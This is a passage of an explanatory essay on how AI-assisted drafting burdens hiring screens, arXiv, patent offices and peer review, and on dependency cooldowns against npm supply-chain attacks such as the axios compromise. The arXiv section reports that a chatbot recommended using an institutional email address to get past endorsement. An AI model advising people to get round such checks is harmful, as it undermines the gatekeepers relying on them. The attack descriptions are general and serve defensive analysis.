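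In their model, whether AI improves screening depends on the covariance between expertise and the boost from AI, a measure of how much the two rise together. A slightly positive covariance is not enough, because people also differ in how much AI helps them for reasons unrelated to expertise, and that adds noise. Screening improves only if experts gain a good deal more than novices.

Cowgill and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 343 people who wrote job applications or business pitches and 801 evaluators with experience of hiring or investing. Each writer wrote about a field they had worked in and one they had not, first unaided and then using ChatGPT to improve the text. The evaluators knew which versions involved ChatGPT and estimated how likely the writer was to have experience in the field.

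ChatGPT made screening 4–9% less accurate. Evaluators' average estimate of the share of experts was 45% with or without it, but ChatGPT made it harder for them to tell who the experts were. They also offered about 6% more money for an outside check, such as a background investigation. The evidence for the loss of accuracy is not very strong, though. The average squared error rose only from 0.30 to 0.31, which could be chance. The 4% figure comes from the evaluators' own uncertainty, and the 9% figure appears only when errors are measured in logarithms.

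The result was the opposite for writers from non-English-speaking countries. Experts gained more from ChatGPT than novices did, and screening improved. Cowgill and colleagues had expected something like this, because someone with a career in education, for example, may know the field's English terms and can use them to steer the model despite weak general English.

Freelancer.com looks more like a case of AI blurring the differences between applicants, since the workers with the most generic proposals gained most. The design of the tool may also matter, because a one-click draft leaves workers little room to use their expertise, whereas Cowgill's writers started from their own pitch.

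Cover letters for permanent jobs are longer and more personal than freelance proposals, so AI might affect them differently. In *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues had 137 students at two Dutch universities write cover letters to one of four large companies, including Philips and Rabobank. Only one group of students could use ChatGPT, and the companies' recruiters graded the letters without knowing about the two groups. ChatGPT raised the grades by more than 0.2 standard deviations, mostly for weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interview invitations.

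The recruiters cared most about motivation and clarity. Students repeatedly asked ChatGPT for help with their motivation paragraphs, but it mainly improved generic parts such as the introduction and conclusion. It cut grammatical mistakes by 39% but also used longer words, so the letters were no clearer overall. The students used GPT-3.5, the best free version in spring 2024, and a newer model might write more convincing motivation paragraphs.

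In a second experiment, Abbas Nejad and colleagues gave some of the letters to 401 other recruiters, who did no better than chance at guessing which ones involved AI. Recruiters who learned which letters involved AI rated the best unaided letters higher and were more willing to invite their writers. Reliably labeling AI use would therefore restore some of the reward for good writing. The researchers could label the letters reliably because they controlled which websites the students could open, which employers normally cannot do.

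### What employers can use instead

Employers have been slow to give up written applications. In 2024, 94% of Dutch firms screened applicants on CVs and 80% on letters, according to figures cited by Wicker, Zaccaria and colleagues (2026) in *AI maakt solliciteren makkelijker, maar matching moeilijker* ("AI makes applying easier but matching harder"). A CV is as easy to polish as a letter, but an employer can check its claims with a university or a former employer.

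Work history and reviews don't depend on how an applicant writes. A freelancer who did earlier jobs with AI can presumably do the next one the same way. But newcomers have no such history. In Galdin and Silbert's data, the share of applications from people who had never had a job on the platform rose from 13% before ChatGPT to 21% afterwards.

Applicants can use AI on a take-home exercise just as they can on a cover letter, so a test measures unaided effort only if someone supervises it. In the Dutch experiment, 18% of the students who were not allowed to use ChatGPT tried to open it anyway and failed only because the researchers had blocked it.

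An in-person interview still depends largely on the applicant, although AI can help her prepare. It also takes the employer's time. Firms sometimes have 250 or more candidates for one job, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *AI Is Killing the Cover Letter*. Interviewing 250 people for half an hour each would take 125 hours, so most firms will first have to draw up a shortlist from the same CVs and letters.

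Freelancer.com also limits how often people can apply. Free members get six applications a month, and the cheapest plan with the writing tool allows 100 for $8.95. Someone with only six has to choose which jobs to apply for, so each application is some evidence of interest in the job, though not of ability to do it, even if it took little work to write.

Galdin and Silbert suggest more short trial hires, which would let employers judge people by their work. Some newcomers already seem to pay for that chance. More than a quarter of workers in the model bid as if they would pay to get a job, probably because they want the review that follows. A low price can get a beginner hired without a convincing proposal, but capable workers with high costs can least afford to bid low.

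## Scientific papers and patent applications

Patent offices have to examine every application for which the applicant has paid for examination, and journal editors have to at least glance at every paper, whereas employers on Freelancer.com can leave most of their applications unread. When drafting takes little effort, the extra work falls on examiners, moderators and peer reviewers (researchers who check each other's papers, usually without pay).

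### A doubling in two years

In a study of more than two million preprints (papers shared before peer review), Kusumegi and colleagues found that researchers who adopted language models went on to write between 23.7% and 89.3% more papers, depending on their field and background. Naito (2026) cites these figures in *Flow-by-Flow* and points out that they describe a one-time jump among adopters, not a yearly growth rate for science as a whole.

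The best source for growth over time is arXiv, the largest free repository of preprints. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions first doubled over eight years, growing about 10% a year, and then doubled again in two years, growing about 40% a year. Commercial publishers also report faster growth. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) puts the rise in submissions in 2025 at about 20% for Elsevier and more than 30% for Springer Nature, whereas the number of scientific publications grew by 4–6% a year over much of the twentieth century.

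It is harder to say how much of this is due to AI. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, compared arXiv's mathematics section with a weighted mix of other sections that had closely tracked it until the end of 2025. From January to August 2026 the mathematics section listed 47,127 papers, 33.5% more than a year earlier and 11.9% more than the mix predicted. The gap opened only in 2026, three years after ChatGPT appeared, which Nee and colleagues think fits a slow take-up of AI, or models that had recently become good enough for mathematical work. Their comparison shows that mathematics was unusual but can't identify the cause. Listings in experimental nuclear physics rose by only 2.6%, as one would expect in a field where most of the labour is in the laboratory.

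The evidence for patents is thinner. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November. Naito takes this count from Nikkei xTECH, a trade publication, which called the surge a mystery and linked it to AI tools that make drafting cheaper. One month of data doesn't establish a trend, and the count doesn't show who filed the extra applications or how they wrote them.

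Accounts also differ on who sends the extra papers to arXiv. Paul Ginsparg, who founded arXiv in 1991, told Singh (2025), who studies how scientists use AI, that new submitters were mainly responsible. The Insider (2026) quoted Thomas Dietterich, the chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council, as saying that a fairly small share of authors was sending many poor papers and taking up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. The mathematics data support both accounts. Between the same months of 2025 and 2026, the number of active authors grew, and the share with at least ten submissions rose from 0.21% to 0.49%. The two groups call for different remedies. Limiting submissions per person would restrain prolific authors but do little about newcomers, who would have to be checked separately.

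Ginsparg told Singh that the effort of writing a paper used to help moderators judge it. ArXiv doesn't review papers in depth. Its volunteer moderators skimmed ten to fifteen abstracts a day, and someone who knew the field could usually tell at a glance whether the author did too. Ginsparg's son asked a chatbot how to publicise a new theory of the universe. In under five minutes it produced an abstract, a complete paper with figures and references, and instructions for submitting it to arXiv. Papers like this can pass a quick look, because a moderator finds the missing steps only by following the argument, which takes much longer.

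Good prose may even have become a sign of a weaker paper. Kusumegi and colleagues found that more sophisticated writing was associated with a lower chance of later publication among papers written with AI, but a higher chance among those written without it.

### Submissions against reviewers' time

Cheap drafting can therefore increase both the number of submissions and the time each one takes, and the two multiply. Naito writes the condition for proper review as

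V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of submissions in a period, L the reviewer time that one submission needs at the depth the institution requires, and C the institution's review capacity. Take an invented patent office that receives 400 applications a month and needs five hours for each, or 2,000 hours in all. Its examiners have 2,100 hours, so they can keep up. If applications then rise by 20% and each takes 10% longer to examine, the office needs 2,640 hours. Either some applications wait, or examiners spend about 4.4 hours on work that needs 5.5.

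Shorter patent examinations seem to be worse. American examiners get less time per application when they are promoted. According to research by Frakes and Wasserman that Naito cites, they then search less, grant more patents, and grant patents that are less likely to be valid. This drift towards nominal approval happened without AI.

Naito's main result concerns growth. Suppose the load V × L grows by a fixed percentage g each year, while the institution adds a fixed number of reviewers each year, equal to a fraction a of its original staff. If capacity starts at s times the load, the load catches up after t years, where

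(1 + g)^t = s × (1 + a × t)

The left side grows exponentially and the right side grows linearly, so the left side always overtakes it eventually. If the institution hires nobody, t is ln(s) / ln(1 + g). Doubling its capacity then adds ln(2) / ln(1 + g) years, which at 30% growth is 0.693 / 0.262, or 2.6 years.

The table applies the formula to an office that starts with twice the capacity it needs. Load grows by 30% a year except in the last two rows.

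| What the office does | Years until overload |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.6 |
| Adds a tenth of its original staff every year | 3.9 |
| Doubles its staff at once | 5.3 |
| Quadruples its staff at once | 7.9 |
| Slows the growth of load to 15% a year | 5.0 |
| Stops the growth of load | never |

Each doubling of the staff adds the same 2.6 years but requires twice as many recruits as the one before. Slowing growth is about as useful as doubling the staff in this case, and more useful when an office has more spare capacity. If an office has four times the capacity it needs, halving the growth rate adds 4.6 years, while doubling the staff still adds 2.6.

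The conclusion fails if capacity can compound as well. If better tools made reviewers 30% faster every year, the load in this example would never overtake them. Naito treats AI assistance as a limited, one-off gain because a person remains accountable for the decision and has to check the tool's output. That assumption is partly about liability, which an institution could change. The growth in load can't continue indefinitely either. At 30% a year, arXiv would receive more than half a million papers a month in ten years. The formula is more useful for planning the next few years than for predicting an inevitable collapse.

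### Peer review, endorsement and quotas at arXiv

ArXiv's first response was to rely on outside peer review. Since 31 October 2025, its computer science section has accepted review articles (summaries of existing research) and position papers (arguments for an opinion) only after a journal or conference has peer-reviewed and accepted them. *Attention Authors* (2025), which announced the change, describes it as an updated moderation practice. ArXiv had never officially accepted either type, as The Decoder noted, but moderators had let some in at their discretion. In a statement that 404 Media quoted, arXiv said language models had made papers without new results "fast and easy to write".

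The rule replaces effort with independent approval, and it takes arXiv's moderators almost no time, since checking for proof of acceptance is quick. But it shifts the work to peer reviewers, who were already overloaded. Some of the papers go elsewhere. The Stanford Digital Repository told the university's authors that they could post such papers there and get a permanent identifier immediately. An author with a timely argument also loses the speed that arXiv exists to provide. The rule can't have done much to limit total submissions, which rose from a record 26,000 in September 2025 to over 40,000 a year later, but it covers only two types of paper in one section of arXiv.

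In May 2026 arXiv added a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain clear evidence of unchecked AI text, such as invented references or a chatbot's leftover remarks. After the ban, they may post only peer-reviewed work. A moderator must flag the paper and a section chair must confirm the evidence, according to ETV Bharat (2026). A critic quoted in Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content "Welcome but Unenforceable"* (2026) doubted that arXiv's staff could do this at scale. The penalty also catches only careless authors, because someone who has a program look up every reference before submitting would avoid the most obvious evidence, even if the paper's argument made no sense.

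Endorsement requires a first-time contributor to find an established researcher who will vouch for them. For years an institutional email address was largely accepted instead, but alumni and hospital staff have such addresses too, and the chatbot that Ginsparg's son consulted recommended using one. Singh wants researchers to discuss having a colleague or co-author vouch for the reasoning in every first submission. That would restore a judgement that a language model can't supply by itself. It would also take endorsers' time, and busy endorsers may sign without reading. A capable outsider who knows nobody in the field would find it harder to submit. Once endorsed, an author can submit any number of papers.

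arXiv deals with that last problem through a quota, which since 1 October 2026 has limited each person to two submissions a calendar month across all subjects. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv works out what good practice with AI should be. Before AI, there was a practical limit to how many independent papers anyone could write, and moderators restricted only people who went far beyond it. The Insider reported that rejected papers count towards the quota because moderators spend time on them too.

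The limit applies only to the person who uploads the paper, so the science blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by having co-authors take turns uploading. The limit affects few people even if nobody does this. It allows 16 papers in eight months, and only 0.49% of active mathematics authors had ten or more in the first eight months of 2026, counting every paper with their name on it. Someone who finishes three papers in one month would run into the limit, but could upload the third a few weeks later.

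A quota per person also doesn't cap the total. If everyone submitted two papers a month, about 20,200 people could produce September's 40,363 submissions, and 40,000 people could produce about twice as many. Naito's calculations assume that V stops growing once the quota binds, but that holds only if the number of submitters stops growing. The quota is better suited to the small group of prolific authors that Dietterich complained about. It may also discourage authors from splitting one piece of work into several papers, which moderators had been seeing more often.

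### Fees and claim limits at patent offices

Patent offices have long charged more for larger applications. A patent's claims are the numbered statements that define what it protects, and an examiner has to compare each one with earlier inventions. The European Patent Office charges for every claim after the fifteenth and every page after the thirty-fifth. The American office charges for claims beyond twenty and for applications longer than 100 sheets. In Japan an applicant pays 138,000 yen for examination plus 4,000 yen per claim, so examining an application with ten claims costs 178,000 yen (all figures from Naito). Requesting examination is a separate step from filing in Japan, so examiners will receive only those applications from the December 2025 surge for which applicants pay the examination fee.

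Applicants have responded to earlier fees of this kind by changing how they write. After the European office raised its claim fees in 2008, the number of claims fell but the breadth of protection stayed the same. American applications have grown longer for two decades because applicants pay for extra claims but pay little for extra length. Patent lawyers advise clients to merge several claims into one. Such rewriting used to take skilled work, which discouraged some of it. A language model can now compress a specification to fifteen pages on request, so a charge on any single feature is easier to avoid.

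Besides charging fees, the US patent office tried to limit the number of claims. In 2007 it adopted a rule that entitled applicants to at most 25 claims, of which five could be independent, meaning that they don't build on another claim. Opponents challenged the rule in court, and the office rescinded it in 2009. The episode shows how hard it is for a public authority to impose a limit, whereas arXiv introduced its quota with a blog post. It doesn't show whether a limit would have reduced the examiners' workload.

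Economists view fees more favourably than this history might suggest. In Achim's model, a submission fee that rises with a paper's scope can discourage weak researchers from imitating strong ones. In an example with two types of researcher, the fee fully restores the allocation that an editor who could see quality would choose, provided that papers are cheap enough to produce. Naito objects that wealth differs far more between applicants than free time does. A fee high enough to restrain a large company would exclude most individual inventors, and the company would still pay it whenever an application was worth more than the fee. Achim wants a fee that sorts good work from bad, while Naito wants to prevent rich applicants from buying up the examiners' time.

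### Paying with waiting time

Naito instead proposes making applicants spend hours of their time on some submissions. Each verified person would have an allowance of submissions per period, and those within it would go straight to the reviewers unless they were unusually large. For a submission that was unusually large or over the allowance, the applicant would have to go to an office, show identification, wait, and show identification again to get a single-use code that admitted the submission to the queue.

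The wait depends on a score that a computer calculates from counts of an application's features, such as claims, pages and references. The computer divides each count by the median for the field, raises any result below one to one, and multiplies the results. An application with three times the median number of claims, twice the pages and half the references scores 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, if all three features carry equal weight. With a basic wait of two hours and a threshold of one, the applicant would wait twelve hours. Because the score combines several features, an applicant who cuts the claims but lengthens the description gains less than under a fee on claims alone.

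Reviewers would work a fixed number of hours, for instance 100 a week in total, and carry unfinished work over. This protects the depth of each review but doesn't prevent a backlog. If submissions keep growing, an office can keep its backlog stable only by accepting an ever smaller share of them for review.

Naito derives four requirements for any scheme that admits submissions beyond the allowance.

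| Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|
| Nobody judges the content at this stage | An automated judge makes mistakes and applicants can learn to fool it, while a human judge uses up review time |
| The scheme takes no reviewer time per submission | Otherwise it would become a bottleneck itself |
| A verified person pays with their own time | Otherwise applicants could invent extra accounts, and rich ones could simply pay |
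| Every submission needs its own payment | Otherwise one wait or one certificate could clear thousands of machine-written drafts |

The last requirement distinguishes this scheme from an ordinary waiting period. Someone who files a thousand planning applications on the same day waits sixty days for all of them. Under Naito's scheme, each extra submission requires a separate wait. At two hours each, 100,000 drafts would take 200,000 hours, or about a century of full-time work. The scheme uses waiting time to restore effort-cost friction in a form that AI can't reduce. The computation that Dwork and Naor proposed for email had a similar purpose, but a spammer with many machines can easily perform any computation small enough for an ordinary sender. Extra machines don't help under Naito's scheme, because the waiting must be done in person.

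People submitting papers or applications can hire others to wait for them, and the scheme allows this. Naito replies that the cost still rises with every submission. That deters people from sending large numbers of submissions that are worth little to them, but not from sending valuable ones. If a paper is worth $40 to its sender and the sender's time is worth $30 an hour, a two-hour wait costs $60, more than the paper is worth. But for an application worth $10,000 with a score of two, the basic wait would have to exceed 166 hours before hiring someone at $30 an hour stopped being worthwhile. Applicants could also borrow other people's identities, file in another country, or use a language model to keep every counted feature just under the threshold. Letting people wait from home would be more convenient, but it would make it harder to tell who was really waiting.

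Waiting at an office would be hardest for disabled people, people who live far away and people in poor countries. A parent with two jobs also has less time to spare than a company that can hire people to wait. Naito suggests appointments, regional offices, a maximum wait and exemptions for hardship, with a limit on how often anyone can use them. Urgent matters, such as requests for emergency court orders, would have an expedited path. Eligibility would depend on the type of proceeding, so a persuasive statement of urgency wouldn't help. A patent application would keep its original filing date, which decides who has priority when two people apply to patent the same invention. Laws that guarantee prompt processing would have to change. A cap on court filings would be especially hard to justify because access to the courts is a right.

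For these reasons Naito doesn't recommend introducing the waiting scheme as it stands. He offers it as proof that a scheme can meet all four requirements at once, and hopes someone will find a gentler one. *Flow-by-Flow* is a theoretical preprint by a single author. Nobody has calibrated the inequality or tested the score against real review times, and the growth rates in the paper's simulation are assumptions.

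With those assumptions, combining a quota with the score delays overload by a median of three years compared with hiring and training alone, from year five to year eight. The benefit disappears in most simulated cases if applicants learn to get around the score within about six years, and Naito thinks they might need only one or two. By year twenty, reviewers could properly examine less than a tenth of the demand under every strategy. The quota is more robust than the score. If the time needed per submission doesn't grow, it prevents overload throughout the thirty-year simulation, although here too the total stays fixed once it has doubled, however many new people want to submit.

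### Reviewers who use AI

Quotas and waiting times are worth having only if the reviews they protect are real. An estimated 21% of the reviews submitted for the 2026 meeting of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, were written entirely by AI. Naito and Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, both take this figure from *Nature*. The estimate calls for some caution because Naito also argues that no method can reliably tell AI text from human text afterwards. In tests, widely used detectors wrongly flagged more than half of the essays by non-native English writers as AI-written.

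Invented references are easier to verify. According to research by Russinovich and colleagues that Naito cites, about one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 at NeurIPS (another large AI conference) and USENIX Security (a computer security conference) contained at least two references that probably don't exist. Peer reviewers approved all of these papers. Checking references is only part of a review, but a reviewer who looked up the sources would have noticed the problem.

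Journals also find it harder to recruit reviewers. In industry figures that Achim cites, researchers accepted 43% of invitations to review in 2018 and only 22% in 2024, while the number of invitations more than doubled. Twice as many invitations at half the acceptance rate produce about the same number of reviews, so the supply of reviewers in these journals may not have shrunk, but it did not keep up with editors' demand.

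*Buying the Right to Monitor* (Hakobyan, 2026) models how AI could make reviewers easier to recruit and less useful. An invited researcher can decline, accept and read the paper properly, or accept and send in an AI-written report. Suppose that accepting brings everyone 2 units of burden in deadlines and administration, and that a convincing report earns 5 units of goodwill from the editor. Reading the paper adds between 0 and 6 units of burden, spread evenly over potential reviewers, with less for more conscientious people. Let γ be the share of the goodwill that a reviewer earns by sending in an AI-written report without reading the paper.

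Without AI, honest reviewing is worthwhile for anyone whose reading cost is below 3, so half of the researchers accept and all of those read the paper. Shirking becomes worthwhile when 5γ reaches 2, at γ = 0.4. Everybody then accepts, but still only half read. The editor gets twice as many reports and can't tell which half to trust. If AI improves until γ = 0.8, reading is worthwhile only for people whose cost is below 1, so the share of researchers who read falls from half to a sixth.

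The model predicts that acceptance rates jump when AI becomes good enough, but the industry figures show a fall until 2024. Either AI reports weren't yet convincing enough at those journals, or many researchers declined for reasons the model omits, such as the number of requests or a belief that reviewing is a duty they should do properly or not at all. Acceptance rates after 2024 would be a better test. If they rose while reviews became less informative, that would support Hakobyan's explanation.

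In Hakobyan's model, discarding AI-written reports makes the remaining reviews more informative but also gives authors more reason to spend time polishing their papers, because careful readers notice polish. She requires that reforms leave authors no worse off, so her editor compensates them by accepting a larger share of papers. Her advice to become less selective depends on that condition and on a detector that works. Detection doesn't discourage shirking in the model, because reviewers decide whether to shirk without considering it. A real journal might do better by announcing its checks in advance.

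### Where scarce review should go

When reviewers can't examine every paper in depth, an editor has to decide which ones get the most attention. If quality were visible, the editor could send reviewers wherever an hour of their time established the most knowledge. Achim shows why the best policy is different when only the authors know how good their work is. If ambitious papers get much more scrutiny, and with it a better chance of becoming accepted knowledge, authors of weaker work will present it as ambitious. To discourage this, the editor gives strong papers somewhat less scrutiny than they merit and weak papers somewhat more. The editor also demands broader work from strong researchers than would otherwise make sense, because breadth is harder for weak researchers to imitate.

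AI reduces the effort needed to add breadth to a paper. The editor then has to demand more breadth to distinguish strong papers from weak ones, and reviewers have to check the additional material. Eventually the distinction takes more reviewer time than it is worth, so the editor treats some strong and weak papers alike. Reviewers then spend more of their time on weak work, so they volunteer less of it. Beyond some point, making research easier to produce therefore leaves the amount of verified knowledge flat or falling, even when the editor makes the best possible decisions. Society may still gain overall, since the research takes less effort to produce. The model is based on the assumption that reviewers care mainly about contributing to science. Those who review to please an editor or to learn about new work early might not withdraw.

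In the version of Achim's model where editors can see a paper's quality, making papers easier to produce never reduces verified knowledge and may increase it. The damage in this model therefore comes from editors being unable to see quality, whereas Naito's inequality counts a good paper and a bad one of equal length as the same load. An editor who followed Achim would spend money on better preliminary screening, or on tools that make checking faster, before restricting how much anyone may submit. Some fields already have such tools. A mathematician can write a proof in a formal language that a computer checks line by line, so people are needed mainly to judge whether the result is interesting. Naito excludes such cases from his argument.

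For other fields, Ma proposes that authors submit a map of the argument along with the paper. It would list each claim, the evidence for it and the assumptions behind it, and show how they connect. Reviewers now have to reconstruct this from prose, as does every reader who wants to check the paper. With a map, several people could check separate parts. Current AI systems still miss many serious errors in whole papers, but they might be better at checking short, explicit steps.

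Ma has built a prototype and says the extra work for authors is partly intentional, because it shifts some of the work from checking to writing. But a language model could draft the map too, and an author who didn't understand the argument could submit it unread. The map would then deter nobody, as with the short explanations that curl requests. It could still help if a false claim with no evidence attached were quicker to spot in a diagram than deep in a paper's text.

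## Waiting periods for new software packages

A new release of a software package usually reaches its users before anyone except its author has looked at it, whereas arXiv's moderators at least skim a paper before it appears. Since 2025, many developers have set their tools to wait some days before installing a new release, slowing a procedure that automation had made almost instant.

A package is ready-made code that programmers build into their own software. They download packages from a registry, a public server such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. Most packages depend on other packages. A modern JavaScript application can contain hundreds or thousands of these dependencies, most of which its developers never see, according to Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026).

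Publishing a new version of a package on npm takes seconds, and anyone can install it straight away. Many projects pick it up without a human decision, because their configuration accepts a range of versions and each fresh install takes the newest one in the range. Others use a bot such as GitHub's Dependabot, which looks for new versions and proposes them to the developers. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida et al., 2026) cites earlier research in which 56% of Dependabot's update schedules were daily and other programs merged about 8% of its proposals automatically. Half of the organisations that Datadog studied had used at least one dependency within a day of its release.

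Developers who updated packages by hand often put it off. That left known flaws unpatched, but it must also have kept many projects clear of malicious releases that were online for only a few hours. Update bots removed this delay, which was a latent constraint in Surden's sense because nobody had designed it as protection.

### Three hours of axios

JavaScript programs use the package axios to send web requests. It has more than 100 million downloads a week, and 174,000 other npm packages depend on it. In March 2026 attackers spent about two weeks deceiving its lead maintainer with a fake Slack workspace and a video meeting, according to his post-mortem, quoted in Openwall (2026). They got malware onto his computer and used his npm account to publish two versions of axios. Techzine's *Axios supply chain attack victim posts postmortem to prevent a repeat* reports that he blamed a North Korean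 group.

The attackers hid the malware in a new package, plain-crypto-js, and made axios depend on it. Two security companies published timelines of the attack: Socket, and Endor Labs in *npm axios compromise*.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 March, 05:57 | Attackers publish a harmless version of plain-crypto-js |
| 30 March, 23:59 | They publish the malicious version |
| 31 March, 00:05 | Socket's automated scanner flags it |
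| 31 March, 00:21 | They publish axios 1.14.1, which installs it |
| 31 March, 01:00 | They publish axios 0.30.4, for users of the older series |
| 31 March, 03:25 to 03:51, depending on the account | npm removes both versions of axios |

The malware contacted the attackers' server within two seconds of an install, according to StepSecurity, another security company. NVISO's *The Axios npm supply chain incident* reports signs of the attack at several of the company's customers, mainly on developers' own computers.

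Socket's scanner raised an alarm about fifteen minutes before the first malicious version of axios came out. Anyone who installed axios over the next three hours was still at risk, because a security company's alarm does not stop npm from serving a package.

### What a cooldown would have stopped

A cooldown makes a package manager (the program that installs packages) or an update bot ignore any release younger than a set age. On 31 March, a project with a seven-day cooldown would have installed the newest version of axios published by 24 March. It would never have installed the malicious versions, because npm deleted them long before they were a week old.

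In a November 2025 blog post, William Woodruff argued for cooldowns by reviewing ten prominent attacks from 2024 and 2025 (Brockmeier, 2026, *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up*). In eight of them, attackers had less than a week to do damage. A fourteen-day wait would have stopped all but one of the ten, a backdoor in the compression software XZ Utils that took five weeks to discover.

A larger sample suggests that most of the benefit comes much sooner. In *A Difference Without a Distinction*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) reconstructed 12 attacks between 2018 and 2026 in which the attacker published with stolen credentials. The attacks produced 41 malicious releases, which stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day cooldown would have kept out 36 of them, and a seven-day cooldown 40. The remaining release has no known removal time. The sample excludes attacks like the one on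 XZ Utils, in which the attacker spent a long time winning the maintainer's trust.

Most of the incidents in 2026 were also short. Except for axios, the times come from *Dependency cooldowns* (Schneider, 2026), a security consultant's running account.

| Date in 2026 | What the attackers released | Time until removal |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March | Two versions of axios | About three hours |
| 22 April | Three versions of xinference, a Python package | Within hours of the first user report |
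| 11 May | 84 versions of 42 TanStack packages, in about six minutes | Within hours of the first community reports |
| 18 May | A version of Nx Console, an extension for the code editor VS Code | 18 minutes |
| 19 May | Three versions of durabletask, an official Microsoft package | About two hours |

Eighteen minutes was enough for the attackers to reach GitHub, where they copied about 3,800 internal code repositories. VS Code had been updating extensions in the background.

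These figures cover only detected attacks. A PyPI package that stole passwords for Amazon's cloud service went unnoticed from March 2021 to November 2024 and had 37,100 downloads, according to *CHASE* (2026). No practical cooldown would have lasted long enough to stop it, and nobody knows how many similar packages are still online.

In *on dependency cooldowns*, the sceptical blogger insanitybit (2025) raises a different problem with Woodruff's evidence. The attackers in his sample expected their targets to update quickly, and nobody knows what they would have done if everyone had waited. The post recommends restricting what an installation can do. A program that installs packages rarely needs to read a developer's passwords and contact arbitrary servers, so a sandbox could forbid it. Sandboxing would limit the damage from a malicious package of any age, but it requires changes to many tools,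 while a cooldown takes one line of configuration.

Santos-Grueiro also tested an optional pnpm rule that refuses any version with weaker proof of where it came from than an earlier version had. The rule flagged 17 of the 41 malicious releases, fewer than half as many as a one-day wait would have kept out. It also blocked installation of 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages, mostly because of one security fix that a maintainer had published by hand.

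### From an option to a default

The bot Renovate has offered a waiting period since 2019, originally for stability, because npm let authors withdraw a package within 72 hours of publishing it, which could break projects that had already adopted it. Security became the main reason in 2025, when Dependabot added a waiting period in July and the package manager pnpm added one in September. npm's own installer followed in February 2026. In April, Homebrew, which installs software on personal computers, introduced a one-day delay for code from npm and PyPI.

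Developers had to switch these settings on themselves, except at Homebrew, where maintainers applied the delay for everyone. Few did so at first. Tanaka and colleagues found that by the end of April 2026, 135 of 1,462 popular projects using Dependabot (about 9%) had adopted its cooldown. Of the configurations with a general delay, 64% set it to seven days. Of the 75 adoptions that Tanaka and colleagues could identify as made purely for security, 43 followed a warning from an automated configuration checker.

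A default waiting period applies even to users who have never read about the subject. Since version 11, pnpm has by default waited one day before installing a new release. In July 2026, Dependabot began waiting three days by default before proposing an update to a new release, as Willison, a programmer who blogs about the subject, noted.

Exceptions can weaken a default waiting period. According to Santos-Grueiro, pnpm requires releases to be at least one day old by default, but it installs a younger one if no acceptable version is old enough. The delay is strict only for users who set it themselves.

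### Choosing the length

A longer wait stops more attacks but also holds back every honest release. Suppose attackers hijack one of a project's packages in the course of a year. The expected cost of waiting d days is

cost = A × u + k × d

where A is the damage if the malicious release gets in, u the share of attacks still undetected after d days, and k the cost of holding back the year's updates by one more day. With an assumed A of 100 and k of 2, Woodruff's ten attacks give these totals:

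| Wait | Attacks that get through | Expected damage | Cost of delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 of 10 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 7 days | 2 of 10 | 20 | 14 | 34 |
| 14 days | 1 of 10 | 10 | 28 | 38 |

The first week of waiting is clearly worthwhile. The second prevents 10 units of damage but causes 14 units of harm through delay, so it is worthwhile only if each day of delay causes less than about 1.4 units of harm.

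Santos-Grueiro's 41 releases favour a shorter wait. At the same assumed costs, the total is about 14 for a one-day wait, which lets 5 of the 41 through, about 8 for three days, and about 16 for seven. A three-day wait would have stopped as many releases as a seven-day wait, because none of those with a known removal time lasted longer than two and a half days. Counting the 12 attacks instead of the 41 releases changes the totals, but three days still has the lowest.

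The result also depends on how often attacks happen. If attackers hijack one of the project's packages only once in ten years, the yearly damage without a wait is 10, less than the 16 a seven-day wait would cause on Woodruff's figures. A small project with few dependencies could reasonably decide not to wait that long.

### The exemption for security fixes

Delay does the most harm when an update repairs a flaw that attackers already know about. Suppose late security fixes account for 1.5 of the 2 units of harm caused by each day of waiting. If those fixes are exempt from the wait, each day causes only 0.5 units. The total harm is then 20 + 3.5 = 23.5 for a seven-day wait and 10 + 7 = 17 for a fourteen-day wait. An expedited path for security fixes therefore makes a longer wait worthwhile for all other updates.

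Dependabot has such a path and proposes security updates immediately. But insanitybit describes how an attacker who has hijacked a package could exploit this by registering a vulnerability in an earlier version with the CVE catalogue. The malicious release would then look like an urgent fix. Readers of Brockmeier's article disagreed about how likely this is. One said that anyone can have a CVE issued, while another thought an attacker was unlikely to want so much attention on the release.

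In this example, if attackers used the exemption to carry out half of the attacks that the wait would otherwise stop, the cost of the fourteen-day wait would rise from 17 to 62. If more than about 19% of those attacks got through, the project would do better with a seven-day wait and no exemption.

Schneider recommends that a company's security team approve each exception, record the reason and inspect the changed code. This replaces some of the waiting time with independent approval, which works only if the team has time to read the code. More releases may also qualify for an exception over time, because AI tools find many minor flaws. If nearly every release of a package fixes one, as curl's releases in June and October 2026 did, people can argue that nearly every release is urgent.

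Since June 2026, VS Code has waited two hours before updating an extension automatically, but it instead exempts extensions from publishers that Microsoft trusts, including Microsoft itself. Schneider objects that these are the publishers attackers most want to impersonate, and the durabletask attack had used an official Microsoft package weeks earlier. Users can also click a button to update at once, and an attacker could persuade them to do so by describing the malicious version as a critical fix.

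### Who looks during the wait

A waiting period protects a project only if someone inspects the new release during that time and someone has the power to withdraw it. Otherwise, the project installs the same malicious code when the waiting period ends.

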